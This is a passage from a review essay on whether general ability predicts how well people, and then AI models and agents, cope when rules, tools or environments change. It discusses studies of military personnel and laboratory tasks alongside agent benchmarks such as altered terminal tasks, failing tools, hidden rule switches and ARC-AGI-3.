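The best evidence described so far about adaptation on the job comes from Pulakos and colleagues' study of 739 military personnel, because other people rated how well the personnel adapted. The personnel also answered questions about their past experience of the eight kinds of adaptation, their interest in them, and their confidence that they could manage them (self-efficacy). Ability, personality and these answers all predicted the ratings. Some of the questions about experience improved the prediction even after accounting for ability and personality.

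This result gives employers a reason to ask applicants what changes they have coped with, as well as testing them. It is less informative about how much a test adds when the employer already knows an applicant's record. In the tank game, ability added almost nothing once the players' earlier scores were known.

The study's timing weakens both conclusions. The personnel were already serving when they took the tests, and their supervisors rated them at about the same time. Someone whose supervisor had recently praised him for handling a crisis would probably have reported more experience and confidence. People who had coped badly may already have left the service.

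Murphy (2015) surveyed 313 U.S. employees online and found that a questionnaire on individual adaptability predicted how well they did their tasks, how much they helped beyond their duties, and how often they behaved in ways that harmed the organization. She also expected the questionnaire to be less prone than an ability test to differential prediction, where the same score predicts different performance for members of different groups, but the data did not support this. The results suggest that adaptability could be useful for hiring, but Murphy did not follow anyone through a particular change.

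*The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes* (Stasielowicz, 2024) describes a longitudinal study of employees during a reorganization that gave them new colleagues or sent them on training courses. Employees who received more information about the changes reported better performance afterwards. The study relied on employees' own ratings and focused on communication, so it cannot show whether performance fell more among abler employees.

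An insurance company could answer that question with its own records. Suppose it introduces new claims software at one branch a month and logs every decision. An analyst could compare clerks who have just switched with clerks who are still waiting, who would be the comparison group that the tank game and LePine's experiment lacked. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a relationship as weak as the −.12 in the tank game, the company would need about 540 clerks with ability scores on file.

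### How well ability predicts ordinary job performance

Without such a study, the best guide is how well ability predicts job performance in general. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, found an average correlation of .16 before any corrections. At that correlation, about 55 of every 100 people who score above average on the test will perform above average in the job.

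In the stock task, the correlation between ability and performance was .21 just before the first change and .23 after it. In the tank game, it was .31 before and .26 after. Ability predicted performance better in these laboratory tasks than in the average job, where the correlation is .16, whether or not the task had changed, so the difference is not evidence that ability matters more when things change.

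The observed correlation of .16 is low partly because supervisors' ratings are imprecise. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlated at only .60, a perfect measure of performance would correlate with ability at about .21 (.16 divided by the square root of .60). With that correction and an adjustment for range restriction, the average in the meta-analysis rises to .22.

#### Range restriction

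Range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when an employer hires by test score, can considerably lower the correlation between scores and job performance. Suppose the insurance company tests 200 applicants whose scores would correlate at .30 with their later performance if it hired them all. It hires the 100 with the highest scores. Their scores are only about 60 percent as widely spread, and the correlation among them falls to about .19. The test was just as useful for choosing among the applicants, but the clerks it hired are so alike in ability that most of the differences in their work come from other causes.

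Researchers can correct for the narrower range if they know how much it has narrowed, but they disagree about how much it narrows in studies of existing staff. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, whose reanalysis reduced the standard estimate from .51 to .31, argue that the range narrows substantially only if the employer used the test to hire those same people, and that employers in these studies almost never did.

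Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that employers select people for ability even if they never give a test. They ask for degrees, which people with higher ability are more likely to have, and hold interviews, in which people with higher ability tend to do better. People also move toward jobs that suit their ability, so a firm's staff differ less in ability than the population does.

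The objection is right in principle, but these routes probably narrow the range of ability only a little. If a company hires the best 40 percent of applicants by interview, without a test, and interview scores correlate at .30 with ability, the spread of ability among the people hired is only about 3 percent smaller than among the applicants. To raise the correlation from .31 back to .51, the spread would have to be about 45 percent smaller, roughly what would happen if every employer hired strictly from the top 40 percent of test scores. Several weak filters together narrow the range more than one does, so the true correlation may well be above .31, but it is hard to see how they could raise it to .51.

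People sorting themselves into suitable jobs also matters less than Kulikowski suggests. If people with low scores never apply to be actuaries, an insurance company doesn't need to know how the test would have worked on them. Only the narrowing in the range of scores between applicants and staff makes a study of staff misleading for an employer.

Kulikowski's second objection is that the .51 and .31 figures cover different jobs. The older figure is for jobs of medium complexity, while the newer one averages over jobs of all kinds, and ability predicts performance better in complex jobs. This difference matters especially when work changes, because a new computer system can make a simple job complex for a few weeks, and an average over all jobs may be a poor guide to how well ability predicts performance in those weeks. Kulikowski also points out that ability predicts how well people learn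 a job and do in training, which the reanalysis of job performance doesn't cover.

Laboratory studies can also restrict the range of ability. In his two 2024 studies, Stasielowicz removed participants who did worse in the last block before the change than in their first block, on the grounds that they had not learned the task. This excluded 49 of the 311 people who finished the first study and 71 of the 371 who remained after other checks in the second. Many of them were probably less able or less interested, so a study that applied this rule would tend to understate the effect of ability. The rule also exaggerates the average loss after the change, because it removes people who did badly in the last practice block through bad luck but keeps those who did well through good luck, who are likely to do worse in the next block even if nothing changes.

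### Practice, warning, stakes and colleagues

The students in *Adaptability to changing task contexts* had far less to unlearn than an experienced claims clerk. When a procedure changes, the clerk's long practice could make her performance drop more, but it could also make it drop less, because she may know the business well enough to guess why the procedure changed. Hambrick and colleagues examined whether ability still predicts performance beyond the beginner's stage. They found the research on music, sports and chess difficult to interpret, because the samples were small and restricted in range, but they found consistent evidence from jobs that ability matters. Ability therefore probably continues to matter as people gain experience. However, these findings do not show what happens to experienced people when their routines stop working, and the laboratory results are the weakest guide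 to this group.

Warning people about a change is easier to study. In the second of his 2024 studies, Stasielowicz gave 300 people a share task like the one described above, with a change after 48 of the 96 shares. He told one group nothing about a change. He told a second group at the start that a stock market crash could alter the importance of the two figures. He told the third group the same thing at the start and, immediately after the change, told them that a crash had happened and that the importance of the figures would be different. He did not tell any group the new formula. The table shows how far the average answer was from the correct one.

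| Group | Last block before the change | First block after | Second block after | Third block after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 1.74 | 3.34 | 2.52 | 2.20 |
| Hint at the start | 1.71 | 3.18 | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Hint at the start and at the change | 1.75 | 2.85 | 2.05 | 2.04 |

The early hint made little difference. The two hints together cut the immediate loss by about a third, and the benefit lasted into the second block but was small by the third. In the first block after the change, people without a hint did not do much better than someone who had learned the old formula perfectly and kept using it, who would have been off by 3.75 points on average.

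In all three groups, about 85 percent of participants said afterwards that they had noticed the change. Even among the 95 people whom Stasielowicz had told about it directly, only 82 said so, which suggests that a few were barely reading the screen. Since most people without a hint also noticed at some point, the second hint probably helped mainly by alerting people sooner and telling them what kind of change to look for. In an earlier experiment, participants were told only that the stock market was now a different one and that conditions could differ, and this vaguer hint did not substantially change their strategies.

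A clear announcement reduces the loss in performance, so most experiments probably overstate the loss that follows when employers explain a change to their staff. Stasielowicz did not examine whether the effect of the hints depended on ability, so his results don't show whether overconfidence explains why the performance of more able players fell further in the tank game.

The stakes are also lower in a laboratory. Participants in the online experiment received €7.80 or a chance to win a voucher, and their motivation fell steadily over three measurements, from 5.3 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Many people who started did not finish. A clerk cannot abandon tedious work so easily, and an air traffic controller's mistakes can endanger lives.

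If ability helped only people who tried hard, low stakes would hide its effect. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) tested the old belief that performance is ability multiplied by motivation. Across analyses of 8,507 to 11,283 people, they found that the effects of ability and motivation mostly add together. Their separate effects accounted for about 91 percent of the variance in job performance that the two explained. If a bonus makes everyone at the claims office try harder, Ana and Ben should both improve by about the same amount, and her lead should stay roughly the same.

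This makes low stakes a less serious problem for the laboratory findings than they seem, at least for findings about the level of performance. But the evidence is about ordinary work, and high stakes bring worry as well as effort. In the choking experiments, pressure hurt people with the most working memory capacity. An able person could therefore lose more when a task changes under pressure than in a quiet laboratory, even if her extra effort raises her performance on an ordinary day.

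Most participants in laboratory studies face the change alone, whereas a clerk can ask a colleague for help. If Ana works out the new rule and tells Ben, he benefits from her ability and their results become more similar. A supervisor who looks only at the results would conclude that ability hardly matters, although the office would have done much worse without Ana. For the same reason, studies of individuals at work could underestimate what a firm gains by having a few able people in each team.

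Colleagues can help only if they are present and know what is going on. Walkowiak explains that at Überlingen the second controller had gone to rest, which broke the rules but was common on night shifts. Neither controller knew then that a delayed flight still had to land. A warning system signalled the danger about 30 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it, probably because some of the open workstations were unstaffed. One aircraft's on-board system gave its crew correct advice, but they followed the controller instead. That system was fairly new, and its rules and instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory.

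Walkowiak adds that controllers handle the vast majority of unforeseen circumstances without incident. Accident reports leave out these cases, which are the ones that could show whether abler controllers cope better or whether staffing and equipment matter more.

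## What happens to high-scoring AI systems when rules, tools or environments change

AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so it makes sense to speak of high-scoring systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the results of 156 language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. It is a separate question whether high-scoring systems also cope best with a deployment change, which is a change in their rules, tools, data or environment after testing or release.

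Many experiments compare an ordinary task with an altered one and report the average drop in performance. That average doesn't show whether benchmark scores still predict which system does best. If ten systems each lose 20 points, their order stays the same and the scores predict it as well as before. To test prediction, researchers need results for several systems on both versions of a task. They also need to measure separately how well each system performs after the change and how much its performance drops.

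### Image classifiers and unfamiliar pictures

Researchers first studied this kind of prediction closely in image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers' accuracy on pictures like those they had trained on with their accuracy on pictures from a different source. The two were strongly correlated across many designs, training set sizes and training times. This held for new versions of two standard picture collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificially degraded pictures and for tissue images.

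The correlation can be strong even when accuracy drops sharply, because every classifier can lose accuracy while their ranking stays the same. The finding is also about systems that don't adapt, since a classifier applies what it learned in training to each picture and gets no feedback.

### Computers that no longer work as expected

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for instance by running commands on a computer, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness. Because an agent can see that a step has failed and try something else, tests of agents are much closer to a task-change experiment than tests without such feedback.

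Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models in the same harness on ordinary computer tasks and altered versions of them. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve each task and list the assumptions its solution relied on, such as that a certain folder accepts new files. Their software then made one of these assumptions false, for example by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same, and nobody told the models about the change. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the ordinary and altered versions of three sets of tasks.

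| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
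| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks. The average drop was 30.7 points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures are a poor guide to how often a change would make an agent fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only changes that broke the original solution, and many real software updates would leave the agent's method working.

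In tests of seven AI models by Singh and colleagues, the models that did better on ordinary tasks mostly did better on altered versions too. The correlation between success on the two versions was .92 for Endless Terminals, .98 for TB-Lite and .97 for Terminal-Bench 2. On TB-Lite, the models ranked in the same order on both versions. Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that strong performance on ordinary tasks does not reliably predict adaptation. They point to changes in rank, such as GPT-5.4-mini's fall from second to fourth on Endless Terminals when the tasks were altered.

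The conclusion and the correlations can both be right because they concern different measures. Ordinary scores predicted scores after the change very well, but they predicted poorly how many points a model would lose. The correlation between a model's ordinary score and the points it lost was −.69 on Endless Terminals, −.36 on TB-Lite and −.08 on Terminal-Bench 2. Better models therefore tended to lose less, unlike the more able players in the tank game, but with only seven models none of these correlations is statistically significant.

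Ordinary scores on Endless Terminals also correlate at .92 with success on the altered tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a different set, which suggests that the high correlations do not arise only because the ordinary and altered tasks are so alike. A limitation is that the seven models differ enormously, and few companies would find it hard to choose between GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3. Among the four best models on Endless Terminals, whose ordinary scores ranged from 89.4 to 97.0, higher scores did not go with more success after the change. GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary tasks but 12 points lower on the altered ones. The same range restriction makes ability tests look weak among people whom an employer has already selected.

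The comparison may also overstate GPT-5.5's lead over the other models, because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once in both versions.

Telling the agents exactly what had changed restored 72 percent of the lost performance on average, and between 59 and 82 percent for individual models. Knowing about the change in advance also helped the people in Stasielowicz's share task. Failing to notice the change does not explain why some models adapted better than others. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was different in about 80 percent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 percent and revised its approach in 77.5 percent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. GPT-5.5 itself classified each step, so these figures are less certain than the success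 rates.

Success also depended on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, though much less than on the choice of model. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 percent of the altered Endless Terminals tasks at low effort and 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, and its success rate was about four points lower at high effort. A model's benchmark score at one effort setting may therefore be a poor guide to its score at another.

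### Tools that fail or change

In the tasks above, an agent usually gets some sign of trouble, such as an error message, but tools can also fail in ways that are harder to detect. *ToolMaze*, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (2026), varies whether a tool returns an error or a wrong result that looks normal, and whether the fault passes after a retry or lasts for the rest of the task. An agent can get past a temporary error by trying again, but when a permanent fault produces plausible output, the agent has to question the result and find another route.

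In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested how four models choose among tools whose reliability changes without notice. Each agent handled a long series of scheduling requests with three groups of tools. Any group could do the job, but only one was reliable at a time. The first group was reliable for 15 requests, and then the second was. From request 41, either the second group stayed reliable, as a control, or another group replaced it. The tools' names and descriptions never changed.

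The table compares the control with a switch to the third group, which had never worked before. The index is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a summary of benchmark results. The last two columns show set-shifting accuracy, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if an agent sends most of its calls to the reliable group after every switch.

| Model | Index | Requests completed, no switch | Requests completed, switch to an unused group | Set-shifting accuracy | Set-shifting accuracy with advice |
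|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 98% | 87% | .14 | .86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44 | 94% | 66% | .38 | .74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37 | 100% | 60% | .13 | .15 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 36 | 80% | 39% | .25 | .32 |

After the switch, the models ranked in the same order on completed requests as on the index. Models with a higher index also lost fewer points compared with the control. With four models, a perfect match in order would occur by chance about once in 24 times, so this evidence is only suggestive.

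The models rank differently on set-shifting accuracy, where GPT-5.5 comes third. GPT-5.5 often called several groups for the same request. One of them usually worked, which kept its completion rate high, but it also made many useless calls. A company that cares only about finished work should prefer GPT-5.5, but one that pays for each call might prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The advice in the last column was an added instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. It greatly improved the results of the two models with the highest index scores but did little for the other two. The apparent poor adaptation of strong models may therefore be partly a default habit that a sentence or two in the harness can change.

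In two other sets of tasks, Ye wrote tool descriptions that presented the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. All four models used fewer groups per request when they were described as rivals. This hardly improved accuracy for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, because the model settled on a group that did not work.

Other research changes a tool's interface but not what the tool does. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes three such changes: adding outdated examples to a tool's description, renaming the fields an agent must fill in, and adding other tools with similar descriptions. An experienced clerk would probably adjust easily to a renamed field, but if an agent fills in the old name, its call fails.

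Programming libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, change similarly. *GitChameleon* (2024) contains 116 Python problems that require code for a particular version of a library. Most differences between versions were new function names or arguments, and changes in what a function does were the rarest. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) found that leading models, agents and coding assistants had only modest success. Both benchmarks specify the version, so they test whether a system can use the right version more than whether it can detect an unexpected change. Low average success also does not show whether systems with higher general scores cope better with library changes.

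Experience with an earlier version of an environment can handicap an agent. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) tested agents that stored memories of their work while the tools and data structures around them changed. Memory methods designed for an unchanging environment often reduced the number of tool calls, but the agents also completed fewer tasks because their memories were out of date. *EvoArena* (2026) found that agents also struggled when workflows, software and social settings changed, and that a memory that keeps a record of successive changes helped. These results suggest that something like the fragile-skill argument may apply to agents, but they concern average performance and don't show that higher-scoring agents suffer more from outdated memories.

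### Events during a task

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and cab booking. This environment changes while an agent is working, whether or not the agent does anything. In one adaptability task, the agent arranges a property visit with a friend and must update the calendar if she suggests another time or place. Other parts test whether agents can search for information, carry out long series of actions (execution) and meet deadlines. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the systems completed.

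| System | Search | Execution | Adaptability | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 79.6 | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 60.6 | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.8 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
| Grok-4 | 57.5 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The 14 AI systems that Froger and colleagues tested ranked in nearly the same order on execution, which requires taking action, as on adaptability (a rank correlation of .96). Search scores predicted adaptability less well (.80), mainly because Grok-4 was good at finding information but poor at acting on it. Some of the 14 systems are the same model at different settings, so the evidence is weaker than the number suggests.

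The benchmark's adaptability tasks are different from its execution tasks and may simply be harder, so the gap between GPT-5's scores of 69.2 and 40.4 doesn't show how much a change lowers performance. In the property example, the user also tells the agent in advance what might happen and what to do about it. Unlike the claims office's midday switch, this tests whether an agent follows a conditional instruction when the condition arises.

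The ranking partly reversed on the deadline tasks. GPT-5 at high effort, the best system overall, completed none of them, because simulated time keeps passing while a model reasons. When the researchers stopped the clock during reasoning, its score rose to 34.4 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. With the clock running, the rank correlation between execution and deadline scores was only about .35. A slower system with higher scores can therefore be the worse choice for work in which conditions change by the minute.

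### Rules that switch without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a series of cases governed by a hidden rule, in settings such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the model used eight pieces of information to choose one of four actions, ranging from mild to strong. It could also invent test cases and see how well each action would have done. There were 12 batches of eight cases. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changed so that one piece of information stopped mattering, another began to matter, and the effect of a third reversed. The model saw its scores but was not told that the rule had changed.

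The researchers scored decisions so that random guessing earns 0 and perfect choices earn 100. Over whole sessions, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9, Qwen3.8-27B 37.7 and GPT-6 Luna 35.1. Three smaller models scored between 8 and 21. In the first batch after the change, the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points. In the last two batches, each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its level before the change. The two weakest models had already been scoring near chance, so their scores had little room to fall.

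Unlike the tank game, this experiment had a comparison condition, in which the same models worked through sessions where the rule never changed. They scored 6.2 points higher on average in those sessions. The difference in whole-session scores did not follow the models' general ranking. It was largest for the third-best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 14.7 points, but close to zero for the second-best, GPT-6 Sol, and less than one point for the weakest models.

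The four models with the highest overall scores were also the four best at describing what had changed, in the same order. This is weak evidence that a high score predicts adaptation, because the overall score includes the cases after the change, and a model that works out the new rule will score higher on those.

The models' mistakes suggest that they did not recheck old conclusions. In 36 percent of the sessions where the comparison was possible, the model described the rule the same way before and after it changed. For GPT-6 Luna, it was 66 percent. Models were also better at learning that a new piece of information mattered than at learning that a familiar one now had the opposite meaning. Requiring more test cases raised the average number tried from 34 to 54 but did not change their scores. Wang and colleagues think the models chose uninformative test cases, but they did not measure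 this directly. Showing models the results of past decisions raised scores by 9.4 points on average.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a much older psychological test of this kind. A person matches cards by color, shape or number, hears only whether each match is right, and has to find the new rule whenever the old one stops working. Results for language models have been inconsistent. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reported that all the models it tested were far less accurate than people and did not improve with longer exposure to a rule, even though the instructions warned that the rule would change. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reached a far more favorable conclusion.

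In the more recent study by Haznitrama and colleagues, ten models took several versions of the test, and the rule changed after five correct matches in a row. When the cards were described in writing, the best models scored within or above the range of 11 human participants. Models did worse when shown pictures of the cards. On the picture version, most of the weaker models' errors came after they had found the right rule, when they either abandoned it or replaced it with one they had previously ruled out.

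Haznitrama and colleagues also found that models' average scores on three tests (card sorting, reasoning and spatial working memory) correlated at .86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .50 to .97. Only card sorting involves a change of rule, so the result cannot show that benchmark scores predict flexibility in particular.

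Flexibility may not be one general skill in language models. Scores on the hard written version of card sorting correlated at only .24 with scores on a test in which a model has to switch between kinds of task during a conversation, though a correlation that small is not reliable in a sample of ten. Adapting to a new rule is also unusually easy in card sorting, because there are only three or four possible rules. If a model's training data described the test, the switch would also be predictable.

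### Training that raises scores without improving adaptation

A model's makers can raise its score on ordinary tasks by training it on similar ones. Singh and colleagues tested how such training affects adaptation in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained one version on 8,000 ordinary computer tasks. For another, they replaced half of these with altered versions of tasks, in which some usual assumption no longer held. The table shows the percentage of new tasks from Endless Terminals that each version solved.

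| Version of the model | Ordinary tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| After practice on ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| After practice on a mixture of ordinary and altered tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 |

Practice on ordinary tasks raised the ordinary score by about 21 points but success on altered tasks by only four. Mixed practice produced an almost identical ordinary score but more than doubled success after a change. Because both versions started from the same model, this is the clearest evidence that models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ in how well they adapt.

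The benefit carried over only weakly to the harder tasks in TB-Lite, where the model trained on ordinary tasks solved 2.7 percent of the altered tasks and the model trained on the mixture solved 4.1 percent. The altered tasks in training and testing also came from the same software, so the model trained on the mixture may have learned to expect particular kinds of trouble.

In *DynaWeave*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took existing tasks and added events that the agent did not cause, such as another customer booking a room just after the agent had found it free. They trained three small models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), on 2,095 successful examples from a more capable model, and tested whether the gains carried over to other benchmarks. One was *CostBench* (2025), in which an agent has to finish a task as cheaply as possible and, in one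 version, the prices and availability of tools change along the way. The smallest model completed 3.0 percent of the *CostBench* tasks before training and 70.3 percent afterward.

On *ToolMaze*, the benchmark of failing tools, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 32.28 after training, about the same as the 32.19 scored by Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, a much stronger general model. Specific preparation can therefore make up for a large gap in general capability. But part of the improvement may come from learning to use tools correctly at all, which the smallest model could barely do before training, judging by its starting score of 3 percent. Training another group on the same tasks without the events would show how much the events contributed.

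### Environments whose rules nobody explains

*ARC-AGI-3* tests whether a system can work out the rules of turn-based games without instructions, including what each action does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, scores systems by how few actions they need compared with people. Members of the public can solve all the games. When the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent, as rescored in April. All the leading models scored too close to zero for the benchmark to distinguish among them.

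By September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, had scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed for it, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

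The two headline figures come from different effort settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

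Changing the harness shifts the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. With the Provider Adapter harness, the effort setting hardly matters. Much of the shortfall on the Standard harness therefore probably comes from the model losing track of its earlier reasoning rather than being unable to work out the rules. For a company deploying a model, replacing the harness could be as large a change as replacing the model.

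A harness can also produce a high score that doesn't carry over to new conditions. The Decoder reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. The strategy was built into the harness and was useless in another game. Neither of ARC Prize's two harnesses contains a strategy for a particular game, so Astra's result is much better evidence that a system can discover new rules for itself.

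Some caution about the speed of progress is still reasonable. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers can train directly for a benchmark, as happened with the earlier, static versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization, but notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

*ARC-AGI-3* tests how well a player discovers new rules, not how well it recovers when a task changes partway through. Players start each game with no habits to unlearn, whereas the trainees in the claims office had to overcome habits they had formed over a morning. In *AdaExploreBench*, models that had learned a first rule reasonably well often kept using it after it changed. A near-perfect score on *ARC-AGI-3* therefore doesn't show how quickly Astra would abandon a rule that had worked well.

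## How far the findings about people can guide judgements of AI systems

In the few experiments that compare several AI models, the models with high benchmark scores mostly also did best after a change, as abler people did in the tank game. Whether the two results have the same explanation, and whether psychologists' findings about people apply to AI systems, depends on what the systems' scores have in common and on how the systems adapt.

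### The case for a general ability in AI models

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of .73 between pairs of benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories, such as math and coding, correlated almost as highly (.68) as benchmarks from the same category (.79). A model that is good at math therefore tends to be good at coding, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

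Scores on different tests are even more strongly correlated in models than in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations between pairs of its eight benchmarks were positive, averaging .82. For the 19 models that had results on five core benchmarks, a single weighted average of the scores captured 90 percent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent in people.

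A general factor would be useful to a buyer if it predicted results on tasks that nobody has tried yet. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. He left out one task at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from their scores on the other 18. His method had an average squared error of 1.16 and an earlier method had 1.47, but the difference could be due to chance. Predictions based only on a model's size had an error of 3.56 and were worse than both methods on all 19 tasks.

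Other researchers make similar predictions for agents and for individual test questions. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) considers forecasting agent benchmark results from a single general score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates what each question demands and compares those demands with a model's profile of capabilities. An analyst could use the same approach before a deployment change by rating the demands of the altered task.

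The best argument for relying on benchmark scores is that a buyer can use them without knowing why scores on different benchmarks correlate. Psychologists still dispute whether general mental ability is one capacity or the product of many overlapping processes, but the tests predict job performance either way. A buyer can treat a changed task like any other task, and in Singh and colleagues' experiment ordinary scores predicted success on the altered versions very well.

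### Size, shared training and related models

Kearns thinks the general factor is mostly a proxy for a model's size. In his data, the main factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared, and it rose with the number of parameters (*R*² = .47). When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48. Because much of the correlation remained, his figures don't support his stronger claim that the factor is illusory. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard and linked about 40 percent of the variance to size. They still found a general factor, alongside factors specific to each benchmark.

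Progress over time also inflates the correlations. Later models are generally better than early ones at everything, so scores would rise together even if developers had improved each skill separately. When Krakauer removed the trend by release date, the share of variance that one weighted average captured fell from 90 to 77 percent, which is still higher than in people. But models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text and, unlike human test-takers, are designed to beat their predecessors on known benchmarks.

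Krakauer sees signs that models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, one weighted average accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. The later group has only four models, so the fall could easily be chance. He also points to the negative correlations that remain between benchmarks after he removes the general factor. But when five benchmarks count about equally in the factor, the remaining correlations must average about −.25, so his average of −.24 is roughly what the arithmetic alone would produce.

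The number of models in these studies is also misleading because, as Hardy and colleagues point out, many leaderboard entries are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting each one separately is like treating cousins as unrelated people. This is a serious obstacle to research on adaptation, because a researcher would need about 29 unrelated systems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .50 between benchmark scores and the performance lost when the task changes. Singh and colleagues tested seven systems and Ye tested four.

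A model may also have seen the test questions in training. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly shifted scores. Similarly, if an applicant had seen an exam in advance, her score would be a poor guide to how she copes with unfamiliar work.

The most important objection for adaptation is that benchmarks may measure what a model has learned rather than how well it learns. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in 591 models but preferred to call it achievement. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices were almost unrelated to their average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of .09). The same scores correlated at .87 with results on *ARC-AGI-2*, a set of novel puzzles, but only six models had both results, so the true correlation could plausibly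 be anywhere from .20 to .99.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world in a second pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as relatively strong at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced math.

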